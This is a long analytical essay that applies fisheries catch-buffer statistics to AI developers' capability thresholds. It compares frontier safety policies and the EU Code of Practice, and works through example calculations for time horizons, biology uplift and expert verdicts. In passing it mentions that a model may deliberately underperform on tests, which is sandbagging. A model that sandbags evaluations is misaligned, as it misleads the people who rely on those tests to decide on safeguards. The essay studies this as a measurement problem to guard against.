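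Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on what all developers do. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One company acting alone might also have been unable to implement some of the safeguards in the older policy. Anthropic cites a finding by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

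In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence of the company's move away from hard commitments. He expected the move to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Critics reply that people had relied on those commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it, and had invited people to hold the company to it.

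Both accounts can be accurate, since the written policy allowed revision and staff may still have presented it as firm. In practice, a safety margin depends on how hard the rule is to change when following it becomes burdensome. When the Pacific council departed from its default rule for widow rockfish, federal law still kept it from setting the ceiling above the estimated limit. Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The company must publish each change and get its board's approval, but no outside body limits what it may change.

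The argument about competitors has some force against a unilateral halt, but less against stating a margin. A company can publish its estimated limit, the error of its tests and the chance of overshoot it accepts, without promising to stop whenever a model comes too close. Publishing these would show how much extra risk the company was accepting because of competition.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

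Google DeepMind's early approach was close to Anthropic's. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To get warning before a model reaches one, it runs tests with a lower "alert threshold".

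In the September 2025 version of the framework, the alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This is again a buffer for growth in capability. A developer could calculate its size by multiplying the expected rate of progress by the time between tests, but the buffer would cover test error only if the developer added an allowance for it. The framework gives no general figure for the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, and it does not say what chance of missing the critical level is acceptable.

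OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. High gives some warning of Critical, but it is a threshold for a different and less severe danger, so the gap between the levels is not a buffer in the fisheries sense. A developer could still mistake a model just past High for one just short of it.

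OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and Astra suggest that it uses judgement to add a safety margin when its tests are inconclusive. Like Anthropic, it also takes competitors into account. Its 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

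### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union has made a margin part of a formal regulatory scheme. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, those that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to include a "safety margin" in that decision. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

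| What the margin must cover | Example in the Code | Closest equivalent in fisheries |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | Sigma that grows as an assessment ages |
| Assessment of the risk | Tests draw out too little of a model's ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | Sigma from repeated assessments, and correction for bias |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | People get around the safeguards or disable them | Second buffer for imperfect control of the catch |

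The Code's reference to the accuracy of similar past assessments is especially close to the Pacific method. A developer could apply it by re-testing old models with newer methods, as METR has done, and using the disagreement between the old and new results to estimate sigma. The Code does not prescribe this or any other calculation. It sets no minimum margin or acceptable probability of overshoot, and it does not specify whether developers should combine the three uncertainties or allow for each separately.

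In this respect the Code resembles the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which required a "very low" risk of passing a limit without defining "very low". "Appropriate" is vaguer, since it does not indicate that the probability should be small. A fixed number for all AI risks would have been hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about the errors, but the Code could have required each developer to state its own number.

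Measure 7.2 comes closest to doing that. It requires developers to report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable, giving details of the safety margin, and describing the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and developers may remove sensitive material, so the AI Office may see margins that are never published.

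Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company may describe its margin for the EU somewhere other than in its best-known safety policy. Anthropic, for example, addresses legal requirements in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and uses the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for its voluntary measures.

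Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office will find it easier to take enforcement action against a developer that states no margin than against one whose margin is too small. The judges in the summer flounder case could reject the quota as too risky because the agency had disclosed the quota's chance of success. If developers describe their margins only in words, the AI Office will have to turn those words into probabilities before it can judge whether the margins are too small.

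### Stated tolerances

Companies still stated few clear risk limits a year after Koessler and colleagues noted the gap. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked quantitative risk tolerances, one of the most serious gaps.

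These scores reflect SaferAI's choice of criteria, and a low score does not prove that a company's models are dangerous. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since published longer and more detailed assessments, but its August 2026 *Risk Report* still states its main claims about misaligned models in words such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anyone applying the catch formula would have to convert those words into numbers. One reader could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and another 0.1 per cent. At a sigma of 0.5, a 5 per cent probability requires a cut of 56 per cent below the estimated limit, while 0.1 per cent requires a cut of 79 per cent.

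The table compares the margins, with the Pacific council's rule for a well-studied fish stock in the last row.

| Policy | What the margin covers | Size | Stated P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Growth between tests and while tests run | Sixfold in effective compute | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Distance from each threshold, shown by an affirmative case | "Sufficiently far" | None |
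| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Whatever a "strong argument" must address, and expected progress in the case of automated AI research | No figure | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Growth before the next round of tests | No general figure | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate margin, though OpenAI has applied safeguards when tests were inconclusive | No figure | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Changes in the risk, errors in assessment and failure of safeguards | "Appropriate" | None |
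| Pacific council, data-rich stocks | Error in the estimated overfishing limit, growing with age | 6.5% below the limit in the second year after an assessment | 45% |

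## A worked calculation for an AI capability threshold

The catch formula carries over to AI with a test score in place of tonnes of fish:

**Action threshold = limit × exp(σ × z)**

The limit is now the developer's estimate of the score at which a model becomes too dangerous, and sigma combines the error in that estimate with the error in the test. For a P* of 5 per cent, z is −1.645.

In the invented trial, 39 per cent of 100 novices completed the dangerous sequence, just under the limit of 40 per cent. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, or about 0.12 on a logarithmic scale. At a P* of 5 per cent, the action threshold is 40 × exp(−1.645 × 0.12), or about 33 per cent. The trial result is above that, so the developer would have to act even if sampling were the only source of error.

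### An upper bound below the limit

A developer can apply the same rule by raising the score instead of lowering the limit. A model needs no further safeguards when:

score < limit × exp(σ × z)

Dividing both sides by exp(σ × z) gives:

score × exp(−σ × z) < limit

Because z is negative, the left side is larger than the score. For a P* of 5 per cent, the left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Keeping the score below the action threshold is therefore the same as keeping the upper confidence bound below the limit. In the novice trial, the upper bound is about 48 per cent, above the limit of 40 per cent.

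*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers developers two ways to allow for uncertainty. Developers can check that the mean uplift is below the threshold, which amounts to a P* of 50 per cent. Or they can check that the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold, which amounts to a P* of 2.5 per cent with an ordinary two-sided 95 per cent interval. The paper does not choose between the two, but it advises developers to set thresholds conservatively and leave a margin of safety, and only the second option leaves a margin.

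If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend more work with a larger sample. That makes sense as long as the developer treats the model as past the limit in the meantime. Otherwise the developer could release the model while its tests were still inconclusive.

P* means something slightly different for AI than in fisheries, because fisheries managers choose the catch but a developer can only measure a capability. Here it is the chance that a model exactly at the limit scores low enough to pass. With no buffer, that chance is one-half, as *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows for manufacturing processes tested on large samples. Models further past the limit pass less often. The share of released models that are dangerous also depends on how many dangerous models developers test, so P* alone does not give that share.

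### Which way doubt counts

Some AI rules work in the opposite direction, requiring strong evidence of danger before anyone has to act. Amazon's safety framework set a threshold at "material uplift" in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised the framework for not defining that term. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, gave a numerical definition of it.

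They had 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. Uplift counted as material only if the model raised any of the experts' measures by at least 10 per cent of its scale, the difference was statistically significant, and the result held both for writing a plan from scratch and for improving an existing one.

Suppose a model's true effect on one measure is exactly 10 per cent in both comparisons. Each estimate then reaches 10 per cent about half the time. If the two estimates are independent, both reach it about a quarter of the time, so the measure fails to trigger the rule about three times in four. Having many measures raises the chance that at least one triggers the rule, but the significance test lowers it.

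Raman and colleagues set the limit higher, at a gain of 25 percentage points. They regard 10 per cent on a single measure as an effect that a developer should detect but need not treat as intolerable. Whether their limit is laxer in practice depends on the burden of proof, because a noisier test makes Amazon's rule harder to trigger and an upper-bound rule easier. With a standard error of 5 points, an estimated gain of 10 points triggers Amazon's rule, and a gain of 15 triggers an upper-bound rule with the 25-point limit. With a standard error of 10 points, the triggers are about 20 for Amazon's rule and only 5 for the upper-bound rule. These figures leave out Amazon's correction for multiple comparisons, which would raise its trigger further.

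In Amazon's study, only the radiological plans met the criterion for material uplift, which led Amazon to add safeguards and retest the model. For chemical weapons, help with the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold, so an upper-bound rule would probably have called for action there too.

Anterola and colleagues use both burdens of proof in one paper. Their proposed trigger for biological weapons would apply when the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeds a set level, a rule equivalent to a P* of 10 per cent. Their trigger for cyberattacks applies only when the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate is above zero, which in practice means the model has succeeded at least once.

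### A limit of eight hours

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes too dangerous when it can complete eight-hour tasks half the time, and accepts a P* of 5 per cent. The limit and most of the error figures are illustrative, but the sampling sigma of 0.36 matches METR's interval for GPT-5.

| What the developer allows for | Calculation | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of 0.36 | 8 × exp(−1.645 × 0.36) | 4.4 hours |
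| Also elicitation error of 0.40 and an error of 0.50 in locating the limit | 8 × exp(−1.645 × 0.73) | 2.4 hours |
| Also a test that typically understates the horizon by a factor of 1.5 | 2.4 / 1.5 | 1.6 hours |
| Also six months of growth, with a doubling every four months | 1.6 / 2.83 | 34 minutes |

The 0.73 is the square root of 0.36² + 0.40² + 0.50², which assumes the errors are independent. The 0.50 means the true limit is probably between 3 and 21 hours. The 0.40 is the uncertainty about the elicitation gap that remains after the developer has corrected for its typical size. Six months is one and a half doublings, which multiply to a factor of 2^1.5 = 2.83.

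The final threshold is about a fourteenth of the estimated limit. If capabilities double every four months, they take about 15 months to grow from the threshold to the limit. About seven of those months cover scatter, two cover bias, and six cover growth before the next test. Breaking the buffer down into months makes it easier to judge, because a developer who thinks 15 months of early safeguards is excessive can say which part to reduce.

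Removing one source of error at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Source removed | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 34 minutes |
| Sampling error | 39 minutes |
| Elicitation error | 41 minutes |
| Error in locating the limit | 47 minutes |
| Typical understatement by the test | 51 minutes |
| Growth before the next test | 96 minutes |

Growth between tests matters most, and the developer can reduce it by testing more often. Testing every three months instead of six raises the threshold to 57 minutes, but this only helps if the extra rounds don't lead to hasty elicitation, which Anthropic found could happen. Sampling error matters least, although developers can measure it best. Even an unlimited supply of test tasks would raise the threshold by only about five minutes, because the other two kinds of scatter would remain.

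The growth allowance depends on which trend the developer uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 107 to 161 days. Across that interval, the action threshold ranges from 29 to 44 minutes. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task difficulty from models' results instead of timing people, estimates a doubling time of about six months, which would give a threshold of 48 minutes.

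Less certain inputs have larger effects. If the error in locating the limit were 1.0 instead of 0.50, the threshold would fall to 17 minutes. If the three errors always pushed toward overshoot together, their sigmas would add up to 1.26 and the threshold would be 14 minutes. The choice of P* matters even more. With everything else as in the first table, a P* of 50 per cent gives a threshold of 113 minutes, and 0.1 per cent gives 12 minutes.

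By METR's revised estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour, would already have triggered the 34-minute threshold, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, is past the estimated limit itself. A developer might reasonably choose a much higher limit, such as 167 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, counts as one working month. METR could not verify that a model had reached that limit, because its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. But the buffer would set the threshold at a fourteenth of the limit, about 12 hours, which METR's tests can still measure, though not precisely. The larger sampling error at that length would lower the threshold further, to about nine hours if the error were as large as for Opus 4.6.

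### A limit on uplift

The biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, allows a calculation with real data. On a logarithmic scale, their 95 per cent interval for uplift at a typical task, from 0.74 to 2.62, is centred on 1.39 and has a sigma of 0.32. If Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a number, then:

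**Chance that uplift exceeds the limit = 1 − Φ([ln(limit) − ln(1.39)] / 0.32)**

For a limit of 2, meaning a doubled chance of success, the number in brackets is 1.12 and the chance of exceeding the limit is 13 per cent. The bell curve only approximates the published distribution, but it seems close enough. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the models helped at all, compared with the 85.5 per cent that Hong and colleagues report.

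| Limit on uplift | Chance that true uplift is higher | Decision at P* = 50% | At P* = 10% | At P* = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | No action | Act | Act |
| 2 times | 13% | No action | Act | Act |
| 2.5 times | 3.5% | No action | No action | Act |
| 3 times | 0.9% | No action | No action | No action |

Anthropic has used a limit of 2 in its own trials. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, just short of the limit Anthropic had set in advance. The scores came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. If those trials had the same sigma of 0.32, the action threshold at a P* of 10 per cent would be 1.32, and both models would have been well above it.

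At a P* of 2.5 per cent, the action threshold for a limit of 2 is only 1.06, so almost any sign of uplift would trigger safeguards. The trial is too small to support such a strict standard. For the same estimate of 1.39 to fall below the action threshold, sigma would have to be about 0.18, which normally takes three times as many participants. Even that might not be enough, because part of the spread comes from differences between tasks, and the trial had only five tasks.

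The decision also depends on which result the developer uses, so a developer who could choose the result afterwards could choose the decision. For completing the core sequence of three tasks, Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The chance of exceeding 2 is 7 per cent, which is below a P* of 10 per cent, so the developer would no longer need to act. The raw completion rates for that sequence give an uplift of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and about a 6 per cent chance of exceeding 2.

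Computer-based tests would give a much clearer answer in the opposite direction. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. Even at the lower end of that interval, their accuracy more than doubled, so by this measure the models exceeded a limit of 2 at any reasonable P*.

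A ratio can also mislead when success is rare, because doubling a very small chance leaves it very small. Raman and colleagues' limit of 25 percentage points avoids this. In the laboratory trial, the upper bound for completing the core sequence was a gain of about 6 points, so the models would pass easily. The largest gain was in growing cells, at about 14 points with an upper bound of about 29. Since Raman and colleagues apply their limit to each stage of an attack, that task alone would trigger action at a P* of 2.5 per cent.

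All these figures leave out the elicitation gap. Hong and colleagues note that 40 per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for help, and they warn against using their results as a worst case. Adding the elicitation error of 0.40 from the previous example raises the chance of exceeding a limit of 2 from 13 to 24 per cent, and this still doesn't account for newer models.

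### When a model never succeeds

The formula fails if a model scores zero, because zero multiplied by any buffer is still zero. The developer needs an upper bound based on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to P* and solving for p gives the bound:

**Upper bound = 1 − P*^(1/n)**

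For a P* of 5 per cent, this is roughly 3/n. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) recommends for small samples because it is exact.

Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 attempts at the simulated 32-step cyberattack and Opus 4.6 failed all ten. They give both success rates as below 5 per cent, but the upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence are 18 and 26 per cent. Showing that a rate is below 5 per cent at that confidence takes 59 attempts without a success. Ten attempts are also too few for their proposed trigger of at least one success, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all ten 60 per cent of the time.

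Attackers who can try thousands of times may need only a very low success rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes, which may be practical for an automated test but not for a trial with people. The bound also applies only to the setup the developer tested. Since a larger token budget can turn failures into successes, Anterola and colleagues would include a fixed budget in the threshold.

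### When a model nearly always succeeds

When a score is already high, the formula can give an upper bound above 100 per cent. If a model scores 95 per cent and the elicitation sigma is 0.40, the upper bound is 95 × exp(1.645 × 0.40), or 183 per cent. The usual remedy is to work with the odds of success, which have no maximum. A score of 95 per cent is odds of 19 to 1, and applying the same multiplier gives odds of about 37 to 1, or 97 per cent. The 0.40 would then have to describe errors in the odds, so the developer could not reuse a sigma measured on scores unchanged.

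Changing the scale does not help if the test is too easy. If a model completes every task, the test sets no upper bound on its time horizon, so an upper-bound rule always triggers action, which is the right default. To show that such a model is safe, the developer would need harder tasks or other evidence.

### Verdicts without a score

Experts sometimes judge only whether a model has crossed a threshold. A yes-or-no verdict has no sigma, so the experts' miss rate, the share of dangerous models they would pass, takes the place of P*. A developer could estimate this rate by adding disguised results from models known to be past the limit to the results the experts judge. If the experts missed one in five, P* would be 20 per cent. Requiring two panels to clear a model would lower it to 4 per cent if their errors were independent, but panels that see the same test results will often make the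 same mistakes. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent would again take 59 cases without a miss, probably more than any developer has.

It helps to ask experts for a number instead. In Amazon's study, experts rated the chance that each stage of a plan would succeed, from 0 to 100 per cent, and another expert joined when two ratings differed by at least 30 points. A developer can use such disagreements to estimate the experts' error, but not any error they share.

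A third verdict, for undetermined cases, is also useful. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser sensors for vehicles, accepts a system if the upper confidence bound on its error is within the limit, rejects it if the lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise labels the result "not determined". The study warns that this third result can hide an exceeded limit. For a dangerous AI capability, safeguards should apply in the undetermined case too.

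The study also divides the permitted chance of error among the results that a safety argument relies on. If a developer tests for four dangers and accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one, each test gets a P* of 1.25 per cent. In the eight-hour example, this lowers the action threshold from 34 to 22 minutes.

### Expert opinion in place of data

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers' thresholds for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities. It proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables such as a model's skill, attackers' behaviour and the strength of defences. Each possible state of a variable has a probability, and new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The network gives a probability that a limit has been passed, which a developer could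 compare directly with P*.

Where data are scarce, experts supply the starting probabilities, which are weighted by the experts' confidence. The weight is expressed as a number of imaginary test attempts. If experts put a model's success rate at 10 per cent with a weight of 20 attempts, their opinion counts as two successes in 20. If the model then fails ten real attempts, the combined estimate is two in 30, or 7 per cent, with an upper bound of about 15 per cent at a P* of 5 per cent. The ten attempts alone gave an upper bound of 26 per cent, so including the experts' opinion allows a smaller buffer.

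That is risky if the experts are too confident. Five successes in ten real attempts would raise the estimate from 10 to only 12 per cent with a weight of 200 attempts, but to 23 per cent with a weight of 20.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with language models would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, so the second forecast was about five times the actual figure. This error was on the side of caution, but the novices also did much better at growing cells than expected, so a developer cannot assume that expert error will always be cautious.

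Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of the method. Little data exists on attacks that use AI, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. The network's structure and numbers also need regular updates. Among other checks, they suggest giving a network the data from before a known incident and seeing whether it predicts the incident. Repeating this for many incidents would give developers a measured error for expert-based estimates, much as repeated assessments did for fish stocks.

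### A proposal for evidence tiers

AI developers could adopt tiers like those of the Pacific council, with a larger sigma for weaker evidence. The version in the table is a proposal, not an existing standard. It starts with a sigma of 0.7, close to the total in the eight-hour example, and multiplies it by two and four for the tiers with weaker evidence, as the council does.

| Evidence | Sigma | Threshold as a share of the limit, P* = 25% | Threshold as a share of the limit, P* = 5% |
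|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent teams have tested the model with strong elicitation, and experts have estimated the limit with a stated error | 0.7, until repeated tests give a measured value | 62% | 32% |
| One team has tested the model, or the test measures only a related skill | 1.4 | 39% | 10% |
| Expert opinion, with few or no test results | 2.8 | 15% | 1% |
| No usable upper bound, because the score is near the maximum or the model may have held back | None | Treat the model as past the limit | Treat the model as past the limit |

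Developers would still correct for bias and growth separately. To replace the 0.7, they could have independent teams re-test older models, pool the disagreements, and then add the error in the limit. If the testers had used a small token budget or had not tried to improve the model's performance, a reviewer could move the model to a weaker tier, as the Pacific committee did with sardine.

The multiples are the weakest part of the proposal. In fisheries they are based on consensus rather than measurement, but they do little harm there because P* is close to 50 per cent. At a P* of 45 per cent, quadrupling the Pacific sigma of 0.5 increases the cut from 6 to 22 per cent. At the much lower P* appropriate for a severe danger, the same multiple lowers the threshold to 1 per cent of the limit, which for many capabilities would mean safeguards on every new model. The draft Caribbean multiples of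 1.5 and 2 would give thresholds of 18 and 10 per cent of the limit, and nobody has the data to determine which multiple is more accurate.

Even so, tiers would give developers a strong reason to improve their evidence. At a P* of 5 per cent, moving from the second tier to the first roughly triples the action threshold. With capabilities doubling every four months, this delays the point at which safeguards must begin by more than six months.

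## Which assumptions of the fisheries rule hold for AI

The catch formula gives an AI developer a result worth acting on only if certain facts about well-run fisheries are also true of AI. The case for borrowing the rule has seven premises, none of which applies to AI without changes, and some real fisheries don't meet them either.

| Premise | In a well-run fishery | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit has a place on the scale that people measure | Scientists express the limit and the catch in tonnes | Holds with changes, but fails so far for biological weapons |
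| 2. Errors are not heavily biased | Often true, though not in New England | Holds with changes |
| 3. Past cases show how large the errors are | Scientists compare repeated assessments | Holds with changes |
| 4. Managers can adjust the regulated quantity smoothly | They can change a quota by one tonne | Holds with changes |
| 5. Managers can correct an occasional overshoot | Most stocks can recover | Holds with changes for models on a company's servers, fails for published weights |
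| 6. The measured party does not distort the measurement | Scientific surveys provide a check on catch reports | Fails at present |
| 7. One body sets the total | One ceiling covers all the boats | Fails |

### Premise 1: the limit is on the measured scale

A test score is only a stand-in for the harm people fear a model might do. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that developers define capability levels too loosely for them to act as triggers. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. If people can read a threshold differently, there is no fixed point from which to measure a buffer.

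The fisheries limit also depends more on convention than its units suggest. The widow rockfish limit rose by 27 per cent when the scientific committee changed the harvest rate. AI developers could also adopt a convention. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that make up a dangerous capability. Developers could then report results on a common scale and might detect a component before a model has the whole capability. Somebody would still have to decide how much of each component is too much, and the uncertainty in that decision belongs in sigma.

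Automated AI research comes closest to meeting the rule's assumption that the limit is known, because Anthropic has published a number for it, a doubling of the rate of progress. Biology is furthest from meeting it. Anthropic found that laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Until someone can defend a figure for dangerous biological uplift, a developer can only calculate a buffer from an assumed limit.

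### Premise 2: errors are not heavily biased

AI tests mostly err in the dangerous direction, as New England's groundfish assessments did.

Developers could correct the bias before they apply the buffer. This should work reasonably well for growth between tests, which they can forecast, and for part of the elicitation gap. They could measure that part by giving a second team more time and money to test an old model.

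A strict P* also gives some protection if the correction is wrong. In the eight-hour example, a total sigma of 0.73 and a P* of 5 per cent put the action threshold at 30 per cent of the limit before any correction. If the test understates the model's capability by a factor of 1.5 and nobody corrects for it, the chance of overshoot rises to 14 per cent. It reaches 24 per cent at a factor of two, and 50 per cent only at a factor of 3.3. With the Pacific council's 6 per cent buffer for fish, the chance of overshoot reaches 50 per cent when assessments overstate the limit by less than 7 per cent.

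A changing bias is harder to correct for. A correction measured on last year's models may be too small for models that make better use of tools, and it may be useless for a model that deliberately performs badly. The premise therefore holds only if developers keep re-measuring the bias.

### Premise 3: past cases show how large the errors are

Fisheries scientists can assess the same stock many times, but each AI model is new. A change in training methods could make the errors in past assessments a poor guide to the error in the next one.

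But the Pacific council's sigma also comes from a mixed group. The council pools stocks whose individual spreads differed widely, then applies the result to stocks outside the group. This is reasonable if the next case resembles a random draw from the past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. A developer needs the same condition to hold for its tests' errors, though the models themselves can differ a great deal.

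In AI the condition fails in a partly predictable way, because errors grow as models become too capable for the tests to measure well. METR's errors, for example, grew between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Developers should therefore give recent models more weight and assume that the next error will be larger than the last.

AI developers also have few past cases from which to estimate sigma, which the catch formula treats as known. Suppose a developer has seven independent past errors with an average near zero and a measured sigma of 0.5. The usual small-sample correction replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails, and adds a little more width because the average error is also an estimate. For a P* of 5 per cent, the multiplier on sigma rises from 1.645 to 2.08, and the action threshold falls from 44 to 35 per cent of the limit, which is tolerable. The effect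 is severe at a very low P* such as 0.26 per cent, where the threshold falls from 25 to 10 per cent of the limit.

Corrections of this kind don't help with a danger that nobody has tested for, so developers would have to rely on expert judgement and a sigma chosen by convention.

### Premise 4: the regulated quantity adjusts smoothly

The Pacific council could set the widow rockfish ceiling one tonne below the estimated limit, but a developer cannot adjust a finished model's abilities in such small steps. A single training run can take a model from below the action threshold to above the limit.

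Developers can adjust who uses a model and with what safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's latest model, and a further delay if its safety work was not good enough by January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the filters that detect misuse did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thought more capable models required. The company also limited its own employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause covered the general release of new advanced models.

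A control rule could therefore set the level of access, much as ICES lowers the advised fishing rate in proportion when a stock falls below its trigger. Let p be the chance that a model is past the limit, e its exposure as a fraction of full public access, and H the harm that a model past the limit would do at full access:

**Expected harm = p × e × H**

A developer that accepts a chance of P* at full access accepts an expected harm of P* × H. To keep the expected harm at that level for a riskier model, it must restrict exposure:

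**e = P\* / p**

With a P* of 5 per cent, a model with a 20 per cent chance of being past the limit could have a quarter of full exposure, and one with a 50 per cent chance could have a tenth.

The rule's weak point is that nobody has a good way to measure e. Cutting the number of users by three-quarters does not cut the harm by three-quarters if the remaining users include the dangerous ones. Vetting users or blocking dangerous requests may reduce harm much more. Restricting customers also does little to prevent theft, or sabotage by a model inside the company. The rule is probably more useful for deciding the order in which to widen access than for calculating an exact share.

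The size of the jumps in capability matters too, because safeguards take time to build. A buffer that covers a typical jump gives the developer at least one training run's notice. Without enough notice, a developer may finish a model before its safeguards are ready, as Anthropic's delay suggests.

### Premise 5: an occasional overshoot can be corrected

A P* of 5 per cent sounds strict for a single decision, but the risk accumulates over many releases, as it does over the years in a fishery. Suppose developers make twenty releases, each with a 5 per cent chance of overshoot. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one overshoot is:

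**1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%**

Keeping the chance over all twenty releases at 5 per cent would require a P* of 0.26 per cent for each. With a sigma of 0.73, that lowers the action threshold from 30 to 13 per cent of the limit. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every model as scoring at the action threshold, and models that score well below it carry less risk.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers often reuse tests from one model to the next and copy each other's methods, so a blind spot in one evaluation will probably recur in others. To see the effect, split each error into a part that all the releases share and a part of its own:

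**error = σ × (√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part)**

Both parts follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two releases. The table gives the results for twenty releases with a P* of 5 per cent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of at least one overshoot | Average number of overshoots, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 7 |
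| 1 | 5% | 20 |

The expected number of overshoots is one in every row, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. Correlated errors make it less likely that any model overshoots, but more models overshoot when one does. If the first dangerous model does most of the damage, correlation is preferable because it raises the chance of no overshoot. If every further model adds to the damage, correlation leaves the average harm the same but makes the worst case much worse. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI evaluations, so the 64 per cent chance of at least one overshoot is best read as an upper figure for this P*.

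Fisheries managers can tolerate repeated overshoots because they set a new quota each time and most stocks can recover. Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic seems to be an example. ICES (2025) estimated that the stock was below Blim, the level at which it may fail to replace itself. It advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70 per cent (Fiskerforum, 2025). *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that a year later ICES advised just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, because the spawning stock was above the precautionary limit.

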